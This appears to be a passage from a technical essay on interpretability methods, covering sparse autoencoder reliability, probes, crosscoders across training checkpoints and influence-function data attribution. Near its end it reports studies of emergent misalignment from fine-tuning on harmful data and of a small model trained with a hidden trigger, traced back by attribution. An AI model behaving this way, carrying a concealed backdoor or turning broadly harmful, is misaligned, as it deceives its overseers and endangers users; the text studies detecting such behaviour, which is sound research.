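Biologists face a similar problem when they reconstruct the past from living species. In *A Darwinian Uncertainty Principle*, Gascuel and Steel (2019) consider a single trait, such as the region where a species lives, on an evolutionary tree with known branch lengths. Biologists see the trait only at the tips of the tree, but want to know its state at the root, in the common ancestor, and how fast it changes from each state to the others. Gascuel and Steel show that biologists can estimate either of these accurately, but generally not both.

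If the trait changes slowly, most of the tips still have the ancestor's state, so the ancestor is easy to reconstruct, but there have been too few changes to tell which kinds of change are more common. If the trait changes quickly, the tips are like independent draws from the long-run frequencies of the states. These frequencies are easy to estimate, but no sign of the ancestor's state remains. For example, suppose there are 100 species and two states that are equally common in the long run. With very slow change, all 100 tips match and are equivalent to one draw. With very fast change, they are equivalent to 100 draws, enough to estimate the frequencies to within about 5 percentage points.

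Gascuel and Steel prove this for models in which the rate of change to a state depends only on how common that state is in the long run. As the overall rate of change rises, the mutual information between the tips and the root falls steadily to zero. The information about the long-run frequencies, however, is greatest when change is extremely fast, and its upper limit rises with the rate.

Another simulation used a trait with four states, like four countries on two continents, where moves within a continent were more likely than moves between continents. At the highest rate of change, the best method got the root's state wrong about 65% of the time, no better than always guessing one of the two most common states. With 1,000 tips and one type of tree, the errors for all estimates were below 25%, but only when the trait changed about once between root and tip.

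That type was the Yule tree, a standard model of how species split, and it is the main exception to the principle. As the number of tips on a Yule tree of fixed height grows, both errors shrink towards zero, because early splits preserve the ancestor's state in many separate lineages and small groups of close relatives at the tips show recent changes. More tips don't solve the problem on trees that describe ancestry within a population, because two long branches usually lead away from the root and the trait can change on both before either one splits.

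Examining more species also doesn't help if they all branched off from their ancestor at once. Suppose 30% of them have horns, and the trait occasionally resets at random. The ancestor may have had no horns, with resets in half of the lineages and a 60% chance of horns after a reset (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). Or it may have had horns, with resets in 80% of the lineages and a 12.5% chance of horns after a reset (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3). Both histories predict that 30% of the species will have horns, however many the biologist examines.

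Other evidence can distinguish between such histories. Fossils, ancient DNA, and samples of a virus collected over several years provide some past states directly. DNA sequences are easier to work with than single traits because biologists can usually assume that many positions in a sequence change by the same rules, so they can learn those rules from all of the positions together.

A biologist who wants to know only about the ancestor may not need accurate rates. In the simulations, estimates of the root were almost as good with estimated rates as with the true ones. If change is slow, the most common state at the tips is usually the ancestor's, whatever the exact rates are. But Gascuel and Steel warn that when the rates can be estimated very well, the deepest ancestral states are probably unreliable.

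### A missing key

A faded trace still carries some information about its cause, but other traces carry none unless the observer also has a second state that works as a key.

The simplest example uses the exclusive-or operation, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Let A be 1 if there was a dog and 0 if there wasn't, and let B be the result of a fair coin toss. The medium stores C = A ⊕ B.

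| A (dog) | B (coin) | C (stored) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether or not there was a dog, C is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so seeing C doesn't change the probability of a dog. The mutual information between A and C is zero. But anyone who also has B can calculate A = B ⊕ C and know for certain whether there was a dog.

B and C together still hold a complete record of the dog, but neither holds any of it alone. A researcher who tested the states one at a time would conclude that neither had anything to do with dogs.

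A less random key hides less information. If B is 1 only 10% of the time, C matches A 90% of the time. If dogs are present half the time, C then carries 0.53 bits of information about whether they are present, out of a possible 1 bit.

An observer who has both B and C can still fail by using the wrong kind of decoder. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, and no choice of weights gets more than three of the table's four rows right. A probe with an extra layer can get all four right. When a linear probe fails, the information may be missing, or the network may store it in a form the probe can't read.

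### How a neural network stores features

To choose a decoder for a network, a researcher has to make an assumption about how the network stores information. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe three common hypotheses:

- **Privileged bases.** Individual neurons are the natural units, so a researcher can read each piece of information from its own set of neurons.
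- **Linear representation.** Information lies along directions in activation space, or in flat subspaces made up of several directions. A single neuron is just one possible direction.
- **Non-linear representation.** Information may lie in curved or more complicated regions.

Most work on sparse autoencoders assumes the linear hypothesis. It allows for distributed codes, in which one feature involves many neurons and one neuron takes part in many features. Suppose that a dog adds 0.6 to the activation of neuron 1 and 0.8 to that of neuron 2, while a cat adds 0.8 to neuron 1 and subtracts 0.6 from neuron 2. Both neurons respond to both animals. But the weighted sum

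0.6 × (neuron 1) + 0.8 × (neuron 2)

equals 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat. It measures the activation along the dog direction, and ignores cats because the cat direction is at right angles to it.

Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles. In superposition, the directions overlap, so two neurons can hold three features if the directions are 120° apart. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the network sets negative readings to zero, it recovers the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0.

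This works only if few features are active at once. If two of the three are active, each gives a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, they cancel out and leave the same activations as if none were. Larger spaces have less interference, since two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 in size. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

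*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* expresses the superposition hypothesis as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + ... + aₘfₘ,

where x is the vector of activations, the f terms are feature directions and the a terms are their strengths. There are many more features than dimensions, but on any one input most of the strengths are zero and none is negative.

Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways, so researchers can't take this equation for granted. For instance, a network might represent the time of year as a position on a circle, with December next to January, in which case no single direction would capture the month.

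### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

A sparse autoencoder has this equation built in, so it describes activations in this form even if the network stores some of its information differently. The researcher also chooses how many features the dictionary has and, directly or indirectly, how many can be active at once.

The method can fail even when all its assumptions are true. *Sanity Checks* generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. It then trained four types of autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

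In the more realistic version of the test, some features were much more common than others. All four types reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of their variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input, recovered 43%.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a close variant that lets the number of active features vary between inputs, recovered three out of 3,200. BatchTopK still accounted for about 67% of the variance, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right features.

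Label scores are weak evidence too. On a real network, one of the random baselines mentioned earlier averaged 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. If the finished dictionary reflected only how the network stores information, it should be the same for any seed.

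Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations, in the same order, with different seeds. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once for the directions the autoencoders use to detect features and once for the directions they use to rebuild the activations. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 45°.

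By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,072 features for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features appeared in only one.

Some of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters embedded in longer words. A researcher who found the first feature and labeled it accurately might not find it again with another seed.

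To measure how often each feature reappears, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. On average, a feature from one run had a match in 75% of the others. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the two groups studied different models and used different matching rules. The GPT-2 dictionaries were also smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found that a larger share of features reappears when dictionaries are smaller.

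The result also depends on how an autoencoder limits the number of active features:

| Type of autoencoder | Typical number of active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a penalty on total activation | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

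The standard type is the most reproducible but gives the worst reconstruction, so choosing a type for reproducibility alone would lose some of what the activations contain. More training helps only up to a point. For TopK with 64 active features, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even with ten times the training used in the main experiment.

Unstable features also matter less to the network's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable features mostly responded to details of spelling and punctuation, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% of labels for stable features.

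### What the dictionaries have in common

Individual unstable features rarely reappear, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that together they occupy much the same part of activation space in every run. The main directions of one dictionary's unstable features gave a good approximation of the unstable features in another.

The circle of months shows how this can happen. One dictionary might have features pointing towards January, May and September, and another towards March, July and November. Each feature is two months, or 60°, from the nearest features in the other dictionary, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. A test that requires 0.7 would match none of them. But both sets span the same plane, and either can describe any point on the circle.

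Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features independent directions and put the other 20 in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, but the 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. This shows that crowding features into a subspace can make them unstable, but not that crowding accounts for every unstable feature in a real network.

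Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found more evidence that different dictionaries divide up the same information differently. Li tried to translate attribution graphs, which record how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next, from one seed's features into another's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect translation and 0 is no better than an empty graph, matching features one to one scored 0.22, while writing each feature as a combination of several from the other dictionary scored 0.57. Only 20% of the directions used to rebuild the activations could be translated with a single counterpart.

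Some of the disagreement comes from the rule for choosing which features are active. TopK keeps the highest-scoring features and sets the rest to zero, so a feature may just make the cutoff in one dictionary while its counterpart just misses it in another. When Li translated only the part of a graph that involved active features, the score was 0.85 with all of the other dictionary's features available, but 0.47 with only its active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference.

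Training on more data makes dictionaries more alike, but Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) show in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that reconstruction is a poor guide to how much data is enough. They compared BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed almost as well, but only 2% of the features matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

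Ghosh and colleagues also prove that such dictionaries converge as the data grows, provided that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same features. The second condition is called identifiability. When it fails, as with the two sets of months, different dictionaries describe the activations equally well, and no amount of data will distinguish between them.

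### Is there one correct dictionary?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) doubt that sparse autoencoders can find a single correct list of features. They trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and found that features in a large dictionary often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one, so the large dictionary's features aren't basic units. They suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, or looking for basic units another way.

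Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of basic units. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K features from some dictionary, and that the features occur in a rich enough variety of combinations. They prove that no other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer features at a time. A smaller dictionary could describe every vector exactly only by sometimes using at least 2K features.

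One example is someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" for the pair. The new word saves space until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" plus another word meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for trees and sidewalks are more efficient, but they would have no advantage if trees never appeared without sidewalks.

The theory predicts that larger dictionaries keep the most common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn text into vectors for tasks such as search. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with about 4,000 features had matches in every larger dictionary, up to a size of 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older method that doesn't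 assume sparsity, the overlap was at most 15%. General features that disappeared as dictionaries grew sometimes returned in even larger ones.

These results conflict with the seed experiments less than they first seem to. The features that persist across dictionary sizes come from small dictionaries, which mostly contain common features, and GPT-2's stable features were also more common than its unstable ones. *Sanity Checks* found the same pattern in artificial data. So the evidence for a fixed set of units is fairly good for common features but much weaker for rare ones, which is a problem for anyone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

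A researcher can allow for this by training several autoencoders and reporting how often a feature reappears. If it rarely does, they can study the subspace around it instead. Reappearance doesn't prove that a feature is real, because every run relies on the same assumptions and could produce the same error. But checking for it can reveal problems that don't show up in the labels. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although many received high-scoring labels.

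### Decoders that do the work themselves

A decoder that is too simple can miss information, but a very flexible one can find structure that the network didn't put there. In the exclusive-or example, suppose an observer has the record 1011 but not the key. If they can choose any key after seeing the record, they can get any message from it. For example, the key 1101 gives the message 0110, and the key 0100 gives 1111.

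Limiting the choice of keys in advance makes a successful reading meaningful. Suppose the observer may use only 16 keys, and one of them turns a 20-bit record into exactly the message they had predicted. The chance of this with a random record is at most 16 in 2²⁰, or about 1 in 65,000. Choosing one of 16 keys contributes only 4 bits, so the observer can't have supplied most of the message.

Interpretability researchers ran into this problem with probes. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe could learn by itself. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be 7 and "run" always 3. Because the labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy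 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a large probe gets 97% of parts of speech right and 92% of random labels. Its selectivity, the difference between those scores, is only 5 points, so it might have memorised the parts of speech too. A linear probe that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points, so its success is better evidence that parts of speech are easy to read from the network.

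Control tasks detect memorising, but a flexible probe can also compute the answer itself. A large enough probe could learn to recognise dogs from raw pixels, and it would still work on new photographs. We wouldn't conclude that the pixels represent dogs in the way a feature in a late layer might, because the probe does the recognising.

Sutter and colleagues prove a much more general version of this point. They study causal abstraction, in which a researcher tries to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher looks for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, and tests it by checking whether changes to one have the same effects as changes to the other. If the map can be as complicated as necessary, under fairly weak assumptions it can align any network with any algorithm.

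One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables from it, and put each variable in a separate place. The test succeeds even if the network itself doesn't compute or separate those variables.

To confirm this in practice, Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a language model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Using non-linear maps, they aligned an algorithm for this task with models that had random weights, and their tests succeeded 100% of the time. They also aligned it with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

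"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" points out that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in other ways, but that the test means nothing without some limit on the maps' complexity. There is no agreed rule for how much complexity to allow. In its experiments, however, the maps needed for perfect alignment became simpler as the models trained. This suggests that researchers should report a map's accuracy at each level of complexity and compare it with the accuracy achieved on a network with random weights.

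### Several explanations for one network

Even strict tests may not lead to a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to let them check every candidate explanation. One network computed exclusive-or perfectly using two hidden layers of three neurons each.

There are several ways to compute exclusive-or from simpler operations. One is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and answer yes if only the first is true. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answer yes if either is true. Both methods always give the same results, but their intermediate steps are different, so a neuron that represents "both inputs are 1" under the first method would represent something else under the second.

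Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on their network and found perfect implementations of each in several places. They also worked in the opposite order, first finding parts of the network that could compute exclusive-or on their own and then interpreting the neurons in those parts. Many parts computed it perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept any explanation that lets them predict or control the network, and stop expecting it to be the only one. This may be enough for fixing a fault, but it isn't enough for finding out what a particular neuron represents, since two explanations can make equally good predictions while assigning different contents to that neuron. For that purpose, they discuss stricter criteria and requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

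## Tracing a state back through training

When several explanations fit a finished network equally well, its training history is another source of evidence. Researchers can follow a feature through a series of checkpoints to find out when it appeared and how it changed, or use training data attribution to estimate how much each training example contributed to the feature.

Following a feature through training requires saved checkpoints, usually some text or images to run through them, and enough computing power to train at least one dictionary, but not the original training data. Attribution requires the training data and a calculation for every example the researcher wants to score, though many attribution methods need no checkpoint except the final one. Much of this research uses Pythia, a family of language models whose checkpoints and training data are both public.

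The two approaches work well together if the researcher knows the order of the training data. Pythia's training took 143,000 steps and covered 286 billion tokens, or about 2 million tokens per step. If a feature first appears between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the researcher can start with the 2 billion tokens from that period, which are less than 1% of the total, although earlier data may also have helped the feature form.

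### Matching features between checkpoints

A researcher can train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, but feature 12 in one autoencoder usually has nothing to do with feature 12 in another. To match features between two checkpoints, the researcher runs the same text through both and measures how strongly the features' activations correlate. A correlation of 1 means two features' activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and a correlation near 0 means they have little to do with each other.

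A low correlation doesn't prove that a feature has disappeared. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tracked features in an image network in two ways. They applied a single checkpoint's dictionary to all the others, which can miss a feature whose direction has changed. They also trained a new dictionary for each checkpoint and looked for the most similar feature in it, which can miss a feature that the new dictionary didn't learn, as often happens with a new random seed. They used the higher of the two scores, so a feature seems to disappear only if both methods miss it. This makes false matches more likely, since the best match among thousands of features may look similar by chance.

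Järve and colleagues also found that features can move between layers, mostly early in training and more often towards earlier layers. A feature that disappears from one layer may therefore still exist in another.

### Training one dictionary on several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints. Suppose there are three, and their activations on the same token are x₁, x₂ and x₃. The crosscoder combines them into one list of feature strengths f, and then uses f to rebuild each checkpoint's activations:

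f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + E₃x₃ + b)

x̂₁ = D₁f + b₁, x̂₂ = D₂f + b₂, x̂₃ = D₃f + b₃.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training sets the E, D and b terms. Each checkpoint has its own D, which holds one vector per feature, so a feature can point in a different direction at each checkpoint. The vector's length measures how much the feature contributes there. If the length is 0.1 at one checkpoint and 0.9 at a later one, the feature contributes mostly at the later one.

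All the checkpoints share f, so a feature has the same pattern of activity over the text at every checkpoint, and only its strength and direction can change. If a state responded to dogs early in training and to all pets later, the crosscoder would have to represent it as one feature that fades and another that grows. To find out whether a feature's triggers changed, a researcher needs a separate dictionary for each checkpoint.

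In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study how language models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer of three Pythia-1B checkpoints, taken after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb at each checkpoint. They then divided the size of each effect by the total size of the feature's effects at all three checkpoints.

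A feature for words ending in "-ists" had shares of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14, so it mattered mainly in the first two checkpoints. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. The model generally relied on features for particular pieces of words early in training, and later used features for broader grammatical categories, such as plural nouns for people. New features kept appearing after 4 billion tokens, although the model's accuracy had stopped improving by then.

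In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, some features specific to one language gave way to features shared by several. This happened less for Hindi and Arabic than for languages written in the Latin alphabet.

Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training a crosscoder on three checkpoints of a model this size takes about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor. They labelled the features by hand and approximated the effects of removing them instead of testing each removal directly. A feature's apparent history also depends on which checkpoints the researcher includes.

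### When outputs lag behind internal states

It might seem simpler to date a representation by when the model starts giving correct answers. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, show that this can give too late a date. The last step of a language model uses an unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. The score for a token is h · w, where h is the final activation vector and w is that token's row. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

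Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw.

The model may therefore start to prefer "are" to "is" because its activations have changed, because the rows have changed, or both.

He et al. trained probes on the activations of Pythia-6.9B. At training step 512, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was no better than chance. The activations contained the information before the unembedding matrix could use it. A researcher who relied on the model's answers to estimate when this information first appeared might start searching the training data a billion tokens too late.

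They also tracked the unembedding matrix with a crosscoder trained on its rows at 32 checkpoints, which requires only the weights and no text. In three Pythia models, the matrix reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600, roughly the first 1% of training. Around the same time, its rows began to group words by meaning. In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy of probes for 35 categories, such as animals, rose from 50% at the start of training to 87% at the end, and all 35 had become detectable by step 1,000. OLMo-2-7B, a larger model from another family, also changed most early in training, but the peak was not clearly different from chance.

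In small models trained for the study, a higher learning rate for the unembedding matrix made the outputs catch up sooner but hardly changed the final loss. So two models can seem to learn something at different times when they differ mainly in how soon their outputs can show it.

The results here also depended on the choice of checkpoints. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features seemed to peak early and then fade. Leaving out the checkpoints before step 256 reduced that share to 0.02%.

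### Features that last through training

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should record how long a feature has existed as well as what it responds to. They studied Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). At each checkpoint, they trained a separate TopK autoencoder on each of four layers. They then matched features one to one between successive checkpoints by correlating their activations on 20,000 tokens, and accepted only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5.

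A feature counted as persistent if the researchers could follow it through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. The smaller model had 51 persistent features and the larger one had 49. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 73% of the smaller model's persistent features and 59% of the larger model's were already present.

To test whether these features mattered, the researchers removed them from all four layers at once and measured how much the model's loss increased. They compared them with two other groups of about the same size. One group had features that were similarly general, meaning that the tokens that activated them included those of many other features, but that didn't persist. The other had features that were active about as often but whose tokens didn't include those of any other feature. The table gives the increases in nats, with 95% intervals:

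| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Similarly general, not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Not general | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the smaller model, the intervals for the first two groups overlap from 0.51 to 0.90, so these figures neither establish nor rule out that persistence made a difference. Comparing both removals on each piece of test text would be a sharper test. In the larger model, the persistent features clearly mattered more. Removing features that weren't general also did more damage than removing general ones that didn't persist, so generality alone doesn't make a feature important.

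Nearly all the damage in the smaller model came from removing features that are hard to interpret, so a researcher who looked only at features with clear labels would have missed the ones that mattered most. Removing the 19 persistent features with the least certain labels did 0.91 nats of damage, although the interval ran from 0.06 to 2.55, while removing the other 32 did 0.001. Many of the 19 respond to fragments of text, such as the symbol that software displays when it can't decode a character.

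Stecher and colleagues also report that what activates a persistent feature settles long before its output direction, the direction the autoencoder uses to rebuild the model's activations. By step 1,000, the features' activity correlated well with their final activity, but their output directions were about as similar to the final ones as random directions would be. Putting the step-1,000 directions into the final dictionaries raised the loss by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, about as much as removing the features.

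This result is partly due to how the features were chosen, since they were selected for stable activity but not for stable directions. The directions may also have changed because the whole activation space rotated, even if each feature kept the same role within it. Aligning the spaces before comparing directions would test this.

Activity at step 1,000 also partly predicted which features would last. Given one feature that would persist and one that would not, a simple statistical model ranked the persistent one higher about four times in five. However, persistent features were so rare that only 4 of the model's top 37 choices for Pythia-160M were correct.

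The autoencoders are another weakness. The researchers trained each one on a few hundred thousand tokens at most, far fewer than the 5 million that proved too few in the study by Ghosh and colleagues. When Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with different random seeds, the number of persistent features changed by no more than 12%, but this doesn't show that each run found the same features.

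A feature's apparent disappearance during training can be misleading. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in the last layer of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39, while the model kept improving. By the end of training, replacing that layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction hurt the model more than replacing them with their average. The autoencoder's features no longer described the layer, so we can't conclude that the network had lost whatever the missing features represented.

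### Features that exist before training

In the paper, 31% to 40% of the persistent features were already weakly active at step 0, when the weights were still random. No training example can have caused these first responses, so the data can only help explain why training kept and strengthened them while other features disappeared.

An untrained language model gives each token its own random vector, so for almost any token, some direction in the model's activation space will respond to it. Many of the persistent features respond to specific characters or word endings and may have begun this way.

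A researcher could separate the effect of the data from that of the starting weights by retraining the network from different starting weights on the same data, and from the same starting weights on different data. If the feature appears regardless of the starting weights, the data probably explains it. If it appears only with certain starting weights, the data explains it at most in part. Retraining takes a lot of compute for a large model but is feasible for one the size of Pythia-160M.

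### How influence functions work

To measure what a training example contributed, a researcher could remove it, train the network again and see what changes. Doing this for millions of examples is impossible, so influence functions estimate the result from a single trained network. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them from statistics to neural networks in 2017. The influence of a training example z on a quantity φ is

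I(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights. The formula has three factors:

- **∇L(z, θ)** is the gradient of the loss on the example. It gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase that loss fastest, so more training on the example moves the weights the opposite way. This is where the minus sign comes from.
- **H⁻¹** is the inverse of the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average loss over all the training data curves around the current weights. Where the curve is steep, the other examples resist a change and the weights move little. Where it is nearly flat, they move a long way.
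- **∇φ(θ)** is the gradient of the quantity we care about, such as the loss on a test question. It converts the movement of the weights into a change in that quantity.

A positive influence means that giving the example more weight would increase φ, so if φ is a loss, the example makes the model worse on the test question. Some papers leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of the score.

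The simplest case is a model with one parameter θ, chosen to minimise the average of ½(θ − z)² over the numbers z = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The best value is their mean, 4. Suppose φ is θ itself, so its gradient is 1. The Hessian is also 1, and the gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, which gives an influence of 6. Removing this example reduces its weight in the average by 1/5, so the formula predicts that θ will fall by 1.2. It actually falls by 1.5, to 2.5. The formula is exact only for tiny changes in an example's weight, but the error shrinks as the dataset grows. With 1,000 examples, the error would be 0.1% of the true change.

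### Attributing a direction

To use the formula on an internal state, we need a φ that measures that state. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, choose a direction v, such as a probe or an autoencoder feature, and set

φ(θ) = v · a(x),

where a(x) is a layer's activation vector for a test input x. With the same sign convention as before, the influence becomes

I(z) = −∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

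This method estimates how much more or less strongly an input x would activate the direction if a training example z had more weight in training. A different x may give a different ranking of training examples, so the result applies to the direction's activation on particular inputs.

Kowal and colleagues also derive two faster methods by replacing parts of the formula with rough approximations. They timed all the methods on 1,000 training examples:

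| Method | What it measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on the model's loss on chosen outputs | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the activation of a chosen direction | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | Activation of the direction on the training answer, minus that on the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | Activation of the direction on the training answer | 57 seconds |

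At these speeds, scoring a million examples would take about 13.5 days with Concept Influence and 16 hours with Vector Filter. The times for the two slower methods don't include calculating the inverse Hessian, so the real difference is larger.

Vector Filter lists the training examples that activate the direction, as a researcher does when labelling a feature. It doesn't measure an effect of training, so it can find the causes of a feature only when the examples that activate the feature are also the ones that strengthened it.

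### Retraining without the influential examples

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly more generally. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad examples were extreme opinions in one dataset, dangerous medical advice in another, insecure code in the third and maths problems with wrong solutions in the fourth. They took a direction associated with "evil" behaviour, ranked the examples by influence, removed those at the top or bottom, and fine-tuned the model again. Another language model then scored how evil the new model's answers were.

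With Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence separated harmful examples from harmless ones better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Fine-tuning on all the insecure code produced an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while fine-tuning on a subset selected for its influence produced a score about ten times higher. The faster methods did well on opinions and medical advice, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the maths problems. This is probably because a wrong sum doesn't look evil, even if training on it makes the model behave worse.

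They also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on ordinary human-written conversations, some of them toxic. Training on all the data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained it on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest, it still reached 67 on instruction following, with an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did no better than ordinary influence functions when they kept very little data, so the more careful method isn't always worth the extra effort.

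These experiments measured the model's answers, not its internal direction. To test a claim about a feature's history, a researcher should also check whether the feature became weaker after retraining.

A smaller experiment came closer to tracing an unknown feature. The researchers trained a model to behave normally unless its prompt contained a secret trigger. By comparing crosscoders trained before and after this change, they found new features without using knowledge of the trigger. When they traced these features back to the training data, examples with the trigger ranked near the top. The ranking scored 0.946 on a measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. This is encouraging, but the model had only 33 million parameters, and its secret behaviour was far more distinct than most of what a network learns.

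### Retrieval by surface wording

A training example can get a high influence score because it shares words with the test input, even if it has little to do with the feature. In one case, a fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge and mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. When Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by subject, ordinary influence functions picked out groups such as legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence picked out groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

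Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured this problem by teaching a model invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function. Because they knew which documents taught each fact, they could check whether an attribution method ranked those documents first. TRAK, a popular method, found most of the right documents at best, but it found almost none after they added documents worded like the test question but about other functions.

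Yu and colleagues traced much of the trouble to how these methods combine scores. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, but the usual score averages over every token. The standard loss also gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts well. If p is the probability of the correct token, the loss's gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, so a fact the model has learned with 99% confidence keeps only 1% of its weight. They removed this factor by using the loss −log(p / (1 − p)), and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test, these changes took a basic gradient method from finding 1% of the right documents to all of them.

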